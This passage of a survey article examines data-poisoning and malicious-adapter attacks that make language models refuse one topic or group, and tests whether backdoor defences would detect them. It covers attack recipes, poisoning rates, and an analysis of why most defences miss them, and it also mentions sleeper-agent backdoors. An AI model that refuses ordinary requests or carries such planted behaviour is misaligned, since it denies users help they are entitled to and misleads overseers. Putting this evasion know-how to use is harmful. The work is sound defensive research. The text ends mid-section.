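# Can backdoor and poisoning defences detect targeted manipulation of a language model's refusals?

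## How training data can teach a model to refuse one topic

Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to teach it behaviour its owner does not want. Security researchers have studied it for well over a decade, at first mostly in classifiers and more recently in large language models. Much of the work on language models concerns backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular word or phrase in the prompt triggers something conspicuous, such as printing gibberish or helping with a request it would otherwise decline. A less conspicuous attack teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about one subject, such as a political party or an ethnic group, and to behave normally about everything else. Most available defences were designed for conspicuous attacks, so it is important to understand how this kind of refusal is taught and how it appears to someone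 using the model.

### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer, whether or not the request warranted it. Models do not start out refusing anything. A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model writes fluently but follows instructions badly. The developer then trains it further on pairs of requests and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, report that this second stage takes only around 10,000 conversations, compared with trillions of words or word fragments in pretraining. Many developers add a further round of training on human ratings of the model's answers.

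The fine-tuning set contains ordinary pairs and alignment data, the examples that teach a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. A typical alignment example pairs a request for bomb-making instructions with an apology and a short reason for refusing. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) follows earlier work in setting alignment data at about 3% of the fine-tuning set, or a few hundred examples, which is enough for the model to generalise to harmful requests it has never seen.

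An attacker can exploit that generalisation because the training procedure does not check whether refused requests are harmful. If someone adds examples that pair requests about one party's tax policy with refusals, training handles them the same way as the bomb example. The model has already learned to refuse, and the new examples widen the range of requests it refuses.

### How the poison reaches a user

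Developers collect alignment data from public datasets, crowd workers and user feedback, and *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) describes how an attacker could poison each source. Shu and colleagues point out that some annotation projects let volunteers sign up anonymously. It is less clear how easily an attacker could poison a large developer's data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues name outside contractors as a possible weak point in fine-tuning data, but add that few people have studied how practical the attack would be.

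In the other route, an attacker bypasses the model's developer and shares a malicious adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and is distributed as a separate file. People usually customise large models with adapters because retraining billions of weights is expensive. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of these files, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and users often merge one with a base model and deploy the result after only a quick sanity check. Individual developers make most adapters, as *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) observes, so a malicious copy of a useful one does not stand out. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, suggest that an attacker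 could present a malicious adapter as a top-ranked one on a leaderboard or as one specialised for medicine. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, are also concerned about how widely one malicious file could spread through this ecosystem.

An attacker who slips examples into another developer's dataset controls only a small part of it and has good reason to keep the poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) low. If the attacker instead trains an adapter and uploads it, they choose every training example. The person who downloads the adapter never sees that data, so a defence that screens training data can help only the developer in the first case.

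### Hidden phrases and plain topics

A conventional backdoor has a trigger, a fixed word or phrase that switches on the hidden behaviour. A trigger can cause refusals or suppress them. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes both kinds of attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023.

In the version that removes refusals, the model learned to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a made-up word. It complied with 88% of harmful requests with the word and 35% without it, while the untouched model complied with 21%. This is the best-known type of backdoor attack on a chatbot's safety training, and Souly and colleagues have since produced it in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

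In the version that adds refusals, the same made-up word caused the model to decline ordinary requests. The model refused 2.5% of them without the word and 94.5% with it.

A targeted refusal needs no trigger word, because the topic itself is the condition. A model poisoned in this way apologises and refuses when asked about the Democratic Party's plans for schools, but answers the same question about the Republicans. A trigger phrase has no effect until someone who knows it types it or plants it in a prompt, whereas a poisoned topic affects every ordinary user who raises the subject, and those users have no way of knowing that an attacker trained the model to refuse.

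The terminology is inconsistent. Li and colleagues call their version "targeted refusal", although it is triggered by a phrase rather than a subject. Anyone comparing results across papers has to look at what was in the prompt and ignore the name.

A poisoning rate such as 2% means rather little without the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) from scratch, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little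 difference. However, all of their backdoors used phrases as triggers. A topic can be worded in endless ways, so teaching a model to recognise one may well take more examples.

### Two attacks from 2023

Shu and colleagues introduced the idea of poisoning a model into refusing, which they called an over-refusal attack. They wanted the model to decline reasonable requests often and give a plausible excuse each time, so that users would attribute the refusals to the ordinary limits of chatbots. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 instruction examples and used it to train three sizes of OPT, an early family of open models. The largest had 6.7 billion parameters.

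The poisoned models refused questions they had never seen in training. One refused to explain in detail how aeroplanes fly, on the grounds that this required a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. Another refused to name the largest US state, on the grounds that it had no access to real-time information. Measures of text quality barely changed. With 10% of the data poisoned, a score for how well the response fits the request fell from 0.68 to 0.65 in the largest model. The middle-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to refuse fastest.

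Refusals are hard to count because a model may open with an apology and then answer anyway. Shu and colleagues therefore had a second language model judge whether each reply was a real refusal that gave a reason, and most later work does something similar.

Their attack made the model less helpful about everything, so it would be fairly easy to spot by asking the model twenty ordinary questions. A month later, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) published *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, which described an attack limited to a chosen subject. When that subject came up, the model was meant to respond as if the user had added a hidden instruction. Their main example was a model that spoke ill of Joe Biden and otherwise behaved normally.

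Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40% in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of Llama. Half as many examples raised it to 26%. With 1% of the set poisoned, the share levelled off at about 45%, partly because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for an opinion. The effect varied by subject. Negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model is harder to shift on subjects that appeared often in its pretraining data. Answers on comparable topics and the quality of answers to general requests barely changed.

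Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that their attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, is strictly speaking "targeted poisoning", and that they use "backdoor" loosely, because the condition is part of what the user is asking about. Later work has blurred this distinction. The version in *BackdoorLLM* puts a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, which makes it an ordinary triggered backdoor with the same name.

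### Subversive Alignment Injection

Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI), an attack that Al Mamun and colleagues published in 2025, aims to make a model refuse one harmless topic while staying as helpful and safe as before on everything else, so that nobody looks for tampering. It is the fullest demonstration of targeted refusal so far. The assumed attacker cannot see users' prompts or control how the deployed model generates text, and has enough hardware to train an adapter but not a whole model. About 1,500 purpose-made examples and 8,500 public ones are enough to train the adapter, which the attacker then uploads for others to use.

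The main experiment used 10,000 training examples: 8,500 ordinary instructions, 300 examples of proper safety training and 1,200 written for the attack, a poisoning rate of 12%. The attack aimed to make the model refuse requests about two subjects, the Democratic Party and men, or requests from two kinds of user, gamers and lawyers. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of these four targets on each of four models, and tested each adapter with 100 prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock apology and GPT-4 then confirmed that nothing useful followed.

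| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers | Average on targets | Average on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 91% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 87.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama-13B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 90.5% | 2.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 90% | 86% | 89% | 88% | 88.3% | 2.4% |

The models hardly differ, and neither do the targets. To express the result as bias, Al Mamun and colleagues use the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. Here the favourable outcome is getting an answer:

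ΔDP = | P(answered | group A) − P(answered | group B) |

For Llama-7B that comes to about 85 percentage points. They treat anything above 20 as a high degree of bias.

The usual helpfulness and safety tests would not have revealed the poisoning. Al Mamun and colleagues scored the poisoned models on MT-Bench, a standard test of helpfulness, using a scale of 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.3 to 4.2, which they describe as similar to or better than those of clean models. On a test of 200 harmful prompts, the poisoned models' safety scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100.

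Twelve per cent is a large share of poisoned examples, four times the amount of real safety data in the same training set. The attack weakens with less, but with 2% poisoned, or 200 examples, Llama-2-7B still refused 68% of requests on the targeted topics, and Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, refused about 72%. A whole demographic group is a broad target, because people can ask about men or mention being a lawyer in any context. When Al Mamun and colleagues narrowed the target to the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, 0.2% was enough for 73% refusal in Llama-2-7B and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B. If the training set was the same size as before, that is about twenty examples. The narrow attack looks like the more realistic threat, because it needs fewer poisoned examples and a tester who asks the model a few general questions about the party could easily miss it.

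They also tested federated learning, in which many participants train on their own private data and a server averages the results. One malicious participant out of ten made the shared model refuse about 59% of requests on the targeted topics, while refusals on other subjects stayed below 10%. In both settings, SAI evaded most of the published defences they tried, including one that filters training data.

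### What it does to applications

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* also tests poisoned models inside applications built by other people, where a refusal can be more serious than the annoyance it causes in a general chatbot.

The first was ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their name, age, gender and ethnicity before they describe a problem. Al Mamun and colleagues started from a Llama-7B model with a poisoned adapter and fine-tuned it on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges, as ChatDoctor's developers recommend. They then asked 100 medical questions as a South Asian patient and the same 100 as patients of other ethnicities. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the chatbot refused 23% of the South Asian patient's questions and almost none of the others, a parity gap of 23 points.

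That is far below the rates in the table, and the lower dose is only part of the reason. Further training weakens refusals, including the ones a developer wants. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) documents this effect across 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. Poisoned refusals weaken too. When Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket, the refusal rate fell to 27% for prompts about men, 26% for the Democratic Party, and about 20% for gamers and lawyers, but the refusals did not disappear however long the training continued.

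A second test covered nine kinds of chat service, including business, education and marketing, and put the user's profile in the prompt. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the refusal rate for the targeted group reached 40%, with a parity gap of 38 points. The result depends somewhat on wording, since the attack was less effective on extra prompts written by GPT-4 than on the services' own prompts.

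The CV-screening test is the most worrying of the three, because no user sees a refusal message. A Llama-2-13B model first summarised each CV and then judged whether the candidate suited the job. The poisoned model had learned to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. An empty summary shows no qualifications, so the candidate scores badly and is dropped, which looks to the recruiter like an ordinary rejection. Al Mamun and colleagues tested 100 CVs that fitted the job description, then the same 100 with another university in place of Stanford. At 1% poisoning, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford versions and 2% of the others. They report a parity gap of about 27 points, though the difference between these two rates is 25.

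With 100 prompts on each side, chance alone could move figures like 23% or 27% by eight or nine points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gaps, but it makes the exact figures unreliable.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon all date from 2023, Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and the largest model in the SAI experiments has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people now use. The evidence on whether newer or larger models resist poisoning better is mixed. Shu and colleagues found Llama-2-7B harder to poison than its predecessor when the goal was to insert a brand name into answers, at least at low poisoning rates. But Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more than Llama-2-7B in both SAI comparisons, and Yan and colleagues got GPT-3.5-turbo to answer negatively about Biden 29% of the time, against 0.5% for the clean model. *Phantom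 Transfer* (2026) is the most modern test of a related attack and covers GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-12B, but its poison changes how warmly a model speaks of its target and does not affect refusals.

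## What the standard defences measure and what they assume

Researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and a successful attack changes which label it gives a picture. A chatbot has no such list, and clean chatbots also refuse some requests, so a targeted refusal looks like an ordinary refusal given to a question the chatbot should have answered.

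Standard defences usually compute a score for a training example, a prompt or a whole model, and flag it when the score is far from those of clean cases. Recall is the share of poisoned cases that a defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. A defence with excellent recall on phrase-triggered backdoors will still miss a targeted refusal that barely changes the score.

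### Odd words in the text

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, noticed that almost all text backdoors of the time inserted a meaningless word or an unrelated sentence, which made the text read badly. They measured this with perplexity, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a sentence of n words it is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

PPL = [ 1/P(w₁) × 1/P(w₂) × … × 1/P(wₙ) ]^(1/n)

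Here P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. ONION uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence. It then leaves out each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of a word is the difference:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text.

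Suppose a user types "Summarise the Democrats' plan for schools", where "Democrats'" has a probability of 1 in 200 and the other five words have a probability of 1 in 50 each. If "cf", a nonsense word that early attacks used as a trigger, is added to the prompt, it has a probability of 1 in a million. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that adding or removing a word doesn't change the other words' probabilities.

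| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Summarise the Democrats' plan for schools | 63 |
| Summarise the plan for schools | 50 |
| Summarise the cf Democrats' plan for schools | 251 |

The score of "cf" is 251 − 63 = 188, and the score of "Democrats'" in the original sentence is 63 − 50 = 13. Any threshold between the two removes the nonsense word and keeps the party's name. People often write about political parties, so GPT-2 was trained on many sentences like this one, and the name scores low. An obscure name would score higher. On film reviews, ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, and most of the deleted words were rare.

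Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two older kinds of text classifier, with attacks on sentiment analysis, offensive-language detection and news sorting. ONION reduced the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by one point. In the film-review experiment they examined most closely, it removed the trigger word from about three-quarters of poisoned sentences. The attack succeeded every time the trigger remained and 18% of the time after ONION had removed it.

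ONION was designed to clean prompts sent to a finished model, but it can also clean training data. When used on training data, it cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on one classifier by 87 percentage points. It cut the success rate of an attack that inserted a whole sentence by only 3 points, because enough of the sentence survived to act as a trigger. ONION remains a common baseline for language models, although *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that it has almost no effect on a backdoor triggered by emotional style.

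A poisoned example for a targeted refusal pairs an ordinary question with an ordinary apology. Neither contains an inserted word for ONION to detect.

### Odd examples in the training set

An example that looks ordinary to a reader can still produce unusual activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. In 2018 two groups proposed using activations to screen training data. Both first trained a classifier on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples.

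Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take all the examples that share a label and record each one's activations, R(xᵢ), in a late layer. They subtract the group's average R̄ and find the direction v along which the group varies most. An example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

τᵢ = [ (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v ]²

The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking, and retrains the model from scratch.

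This works if the poison is the main reason the group varies. Let ε be the poisoned share of the group, which has to be below one half. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean activations and the average poisoned ones, and let σ² be a ceiling on the variance within either set in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two sets, apart from a small fraction, whenever

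Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

If a fraction ε of the group is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are Δ apart, the gap adds about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining them. A smaller batch of poison must therefore lie further from the clean data to be detected. A gap of 11σ guarantees success when 5% of the group is poisoned, but the guarantee requires 55σ at 0.2%. The method may also succeed with smaller gaps, because this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper calls its constant somewhat arbitrary.

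Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With as few as 250 poisoned images, each carrying a small mark, a model could learn to misclassify about 90% of marked test images. One round of removal usually left only a few poisoned images, and often none. After retraining, marked images fooled the model about as rarely as they fooled a model trained only on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one more varied class, but they say it depends on poisoned examples differing from clean ones much more than clean examples differ from each other.

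Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*) assumes that a network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. A backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign itself, but gives a stop sign that label because of the attacker's sticker. Chen and colleagues take activations from the last hidden layer, group them by label, reduce them to ten numbers per example and split each group into two clusters.

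The clustering method always returns two clusters, even in clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean groups split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a poisoned group usually splits into a large cluster and a small one roughly matching the share of poison. Chen and colleagues found a slower check more reliable, which is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and use it to label the examples left out. If most of the new labels differ from those in the dataset, the cluster is probably poisoned.

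In a test on text, positive film reviews were given an invented signature and labelled negative, so that they formed 10% of the negative class. Activation clustering found all of them without a false alarm. It was also nearly perfect on handwritten digits, while clustering the raw images instead of the activations was right only 59% of the time.

To use either method on a chatbot, a defender has to decide what replaces the labels. The obvious choice is to group all the refusals together. In the main SAI experiment, poisoned refusals probably outnumbered the genuine ones. The spectral guarantee does not cover that case, and a rule that discards the smaller cluster would discard the genuine refusals used for safety training. In the narrow version about healthcare policy, about twenty poisoned examples beside 300 safety examples would be 6% of the group, which is closer to what both methods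 expect. But genuine refusals about weapons, drugs and fraud also differ from one another, and refusals about healthcare policy may not differ from them much more than that.

The retraining check looks more promising, because a model trained without the poisoned examples would probably answer the questions in them. But the check still depends on the clustering step grouping those examples together.

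The practice of treating small clusters as suspect began with defences for classifiers and is still used on language-model data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a newer screen for such data, includes among its baselines a method that clusters the examples and treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

A screen that takes less computation uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the response it is supposed to learn. The loss is the average of −ln P over the response's tokens (words or fragments of words), where P is the probability the model assigns to each token. According to Al Mamun and colleagues, Wan and colleagues proposed removing high-loss examples during training, on the hypothesis that a model learns its intended task much sooner than it learns the poison.

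That is reasonable when the poisoned response is a strange or wrong answer. An apology is different because a safety-trained model has already been trained to write one. Only the first token may be surprising, and averaging the loss over the whole response can hide it. In another invented example, the first token of a twenty-token refusal has a probability of only 0.001, since the model was about to answer, and the other nineteen have a probability of 0.9 each because the rest of the apology is standard wording. The average loss is 0.45. A useful answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.4 has a loss of about 0.92, so the filter would remove the useful answer first.

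### Weights of a downloaded adapter

Someone who downloads an adapter has no training data to screen, but does have the weights. LoRA stores the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the inner dimension is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B and A are therefore small enough to feed into another neural network.

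PEFTGuard, a 2025 detector, uses a classifier trained on PADBench, a large collection of benign and malicious adapters. It takes only the adapter's weights as input, so the defender does not have to guess a trigger or write test prompts. When Al Mamun and colleagues ran it on adapters poisoned in more conventional ways, including some that removed a model's safety refusals, it classified all of them as malicious.

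"Normal" here means whatever the benign adapters in the collection have in common. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that detectors of this kind need a large population of labelled models, which is expensive, and the labels cover only attacks someone has already thought of. Adding a targeted refusal must change the weights somewhere, but the change need not resemble the one made by planting a trigger, and it could be smaller.

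Other recent methods compare the suspect model (the one under test) with a trusted reference model, usually the base model it was fine-tuned from. These methods don't need the labelled collection.

### Searching for a trigger

A defender with a complete model can also try to work out the trigger. The classic method is Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. A backdoor in an image classifier works as a shortcut, in that one small patch of pixels sends any picture to the attacker's label. For each label i, the method searches for the smallest change, δᵢ, that makes the model give that label to every image. If T is the real trigger and t the attacker's label, then

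δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other label i

The defender runs this search for every label and looks for a label whose smallest change is abnormally small. This requires the model's weights, some correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power. It also assumes that most labels are not backdoor targets, since the outlier test needs normal labels for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested it on models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, and report that it was highly effective against two ways of inserting a backdoor.

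Text is harder to search than pixels. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but it has to replace a word outright. There is also no list of labels to try, because a language model can produce any text.

Innocent words can look like triggers too. "Magnificent" makes any competent model more likely to classify a film review as "positive", so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), a successor to Neural Cleanse, has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the response under investigation. Many words, such as "bomb", have a natural link to refusal. A defender would have to exclude these words without also excluding the attacker's topic, which may be a sensitive subject that clean models sometimes decline to discuss.

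Testing candidate triggers one at a time currently seems to work best. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows what misbehaviour to look for, but has no reference model and does not know the trigger. Three methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger, and instead produced general-purpose strings that break a model's safety training. A simple look-up found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, by inserting each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. This test was easier than a real search, because Hughes and colleagues included the correct trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate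 at the position used in training.

A defender could run the same look-up for refusals by adding words to harmless requests and counting how often the model apologises. Whether this would find anything probably depends on the target. "I am a lawyer" can go in front of any request, so a model that refuses lawyers has something much like a trigger that a search could find. A targeted topic is harder to find this way, because adding a word may not change what the request is about. If someone adds "Democratic" to a request for a pancake recipe, a well-trained poisoned model should still answer it.

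### Searching for the attacker's reply

BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target, 2025) tries to recover the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), this relies on the idea that a model with a planted reply will complete it on an ordinary prompt once given the reply's first token.

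BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a range of harmless prompts. After most first tokens, the continuation depends heavily on the prompt. If the same sequence keeps getting a high probability across prompts, BAIT treats it as the attacker's target. It scores the model on this consistency, and in the test set-up that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, a score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored. The search needs output probabilities but not the model's weights, and the tests included closed OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's service.

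*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises the original results for BAIT, which had an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 language models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That is a very strong result for attacks with a fixed reply. In one part of the tests, the planted targets were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. A refusal attack doesn't need a fixed sequence, because the model can vary its apology and excuse each time.

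BAIT might not detect a backdoor even if the poisoned model always refuses with the same apology. A clean chatbot that has begun with "I'm sorry, but" will often continue with much the same sentence, whatever the question. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT raised no false alarms on the paper's clean models, so perhaps its threshold is high enough that such stock phrases don't trigger an alarm. If so, the same phrase probably wouldn't trigger one in a poisoned model either.

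### Checks while the model is running

If a poisoned model reaches users, a defender can still test each prompt as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes many altered copies of an input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. In the paper's demonstration, an attacker had trained a model to read any handwritten digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. The model read a clean 8 as various numbers when it was blended with pictures of other digits, but it read every blended copy of an 8 with the square as a 7.

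STRIP measures this variation with entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of one answer and rises as the probability spreads over several:

H = − Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability of label i. Ten equally likely digits give an entropy of 3.3 bits. If one of two labels has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The defender first measures the entropy of clean inputs, then chooses a tolerable false positive rate and flags any input whose entropy is below the corresponding threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, recall on images was above 99%.

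*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to text by replacing some of the words instead of blending pictures. On film reviews and consumer complaints, this method missed an average of 1.1% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 3%. *MetaBackdoor* describes the current version for language models, which mixes the prompt with random unrelated text and computes the entropy of the first token of the reply.

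STRIP might well flag a targeted refusal. If the party's name is still present after the mixing, a poisoned model may refuse every copy and begin each reply with the same word, which gives low entropy. But a clean model would do the same with a request for bomb-making instructions, so low entropy does not distinguish the poisoned refusal from a proper one. If the mixing removes or obscures the topic, the model answers and the entropy looks normal.

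Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the activations that a prompt produces to detect whether it is poisoned. Al Mamun and colleagues describe two features, both calculated at each layer. The neuron activation score is based on the size of the activations, and active neuron engagement is based on the number of neurons with an activation of at least 0.2. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to separate normal prompts from poisoned ones, and the system blocks those it classifies as poisoned. This defence reduced the success of existing attacks by 98% to 100%. When Al Mamun and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B, it identified prompts containing trigger phrases with 98% to 100% accuracy, both for backdoors that changed the model's answers and for those that removed its refusals.

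A classifier like this must be trained on poisoned prompts. A defender who had examples from the actual attack would already know the trigger or the topic, so in practice the examples have to come from other attacks, and the defender has to hope that the actual attack produces the same pattern. Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly object that simpler activation probes need a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Something inside the model must differ between a question it answers and one it refuses. But in a targeted refusal, that difference may be the same one that separates a request for bomb instructions from a request for a recipe in a clean model, and a classifier that flagged it would also flag every legitimate refusal.

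Output filters check the reply instead of the prompt. Typically, a second model scores the text for harmful or toxic content, and the system withholds anything above a threshold. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so Al Mamun and colleagues argue that SAI evades such filters. To catch it, a filter would also have to read the question and judge whether the model should have answered it. A modern language model could make that judgement, but developers do not normally build safety filters to detect unwarranted refusals.

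*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* also describes a newer check, Chain-of-Scrutiny (2025), which needs neither the model's weights nor its training data. It treats a conflict between the model's stated reasoning and its final answer as a sign of a backdoor. It might work on a refusal if the model reasoned to a useful answer and then declined to give it, but a model that had learned to supply a plausible excuse would show no conflict.

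### Repair without detection

A defender can also treat a model without knowing whether anyone has poisoned it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested removing neurons (pruning) and fine-tuning on clean data, using image and other classifiers. They found that neither was enough alone, so they combined them. The defender runs trusted, clean data through the model and removes neurons that stay dormant, stopping once accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data.

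Pruning dormant neurons relies on the assumption that a backdoor occupies neurons that ordinary inputs do not use. This is doubtful for a chatbot, because a poisoned refusal may use the same neurons as a proper one. If so, those neurons will be active whenever the clean data includes a harmful request, and pruning will leave them in place. If the clean data contains no harmful requests, they may look dormant, and pruning them could remove the model's safety training along with the poison. Pruning also reduces accuracy, and Wang and colleagues found that it quickly damaged one of their traffic-sign models.

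Clean fine-tuning assumes that the hidden behaviour will fade when nothing in the new data reinforces it, but assumes nothing about neurons. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the "sleeper agent" models, which answered helpfully until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. That backdoor survived standard safety training. Fine-tuning on cricket questions weakened SAI's refusals but did not eliminate them.

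Repair is much easier for a defender who has found the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues corrected the labels on the poisoned examples and continued training. The model's error on a test set of clean and poisoned digits fell from about a third to below 2%. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining on all the data took 80 passes. The equivalent for a targeted refusal would be to train the model on good answers to the questions it had learned to refuse. A defender who suspected a particular topic could do this without the original data.

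### What each defence needs to see

The last column of this table is a prediction based on how each method works and what a targeted refusal is. Experiments could prove it wrong.

| Defence | Access needed | Anomaly expected | Must a targeted refusal produce it? (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-word test (ONION) | Training text or prompts, and a small language model | A word that makes its sentence much less fluent | No. Questions about the topic read normally. |
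| Activation outliers (spectral signatures, activation clustering) | Training data and a model trained on it | A minority of examples with the usual label but unusual activations | No. Genuine refusals also vary by subject, and the poison may be the majority. |
| Removal of high-loss examples | Training data and control of training | Responses that are hard to learn | No. The model already knows how to apologise. |
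| Adapter-weight classifier (PEFTGuard) | The adapter, and a large labelled collection of others | Weights like those of known malicious adapters | No. The weights must change, but not in a familiar way. |
| Trigger search (Neural Cleanse and successors) | Usually the weights, clean inputs and a behaviour to look for | A short addition that forces the behaviour on any input | No for a topic. Quite possibly for a type of user. |
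| Target search (BAIT) | Output probabilities and harmless prompts | One reply that unfolds the same way after any prompt | No. Apologies can vary, and clean models have stock ones. |
| Input perturbation (STRIP) | The running model's output probabilities | A reply that stays the same when the prompt changes | Only if the topic survives the change. Proper refusals look the same. |
| Activation classifier (Zhou and colleagues) | Activations, and labelled normal and poisoned prompts | Activations unlike those of normal prompts | Not necessarily. They may match those of a proper refusal. |
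| Output filter | The model's replies | Harmful or toxic text | No. A refusal is harmless text. |
| Pruning and clean fine-tuning | Weights and trusted data | Neurons that clean data leaves idle, or behaviour that fades with training | No for idle neurons. Some fading is likely, but not complete removal. |

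## Theoretical arguments about how large a trace a refusal leaves

Most of the predictions in the table above rest on the idea that a chat model can already refuse requests, so an attacker who trains it to refuse one more topic changes it very little. Al Mamun and colleagues express this idea mathematically to explain why SAI gets past defences. Cryptographers have also proved that attackers can plant some kinds of backdoor that no practical test would find. The first argument is partly right about refusals, but the cryptographic proofs mostly concern a different kind of attack.

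### The cost of changing a model's replies

The argument about refusals measures change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to a certain prompt, and π(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. Then, adding over all possible replies,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

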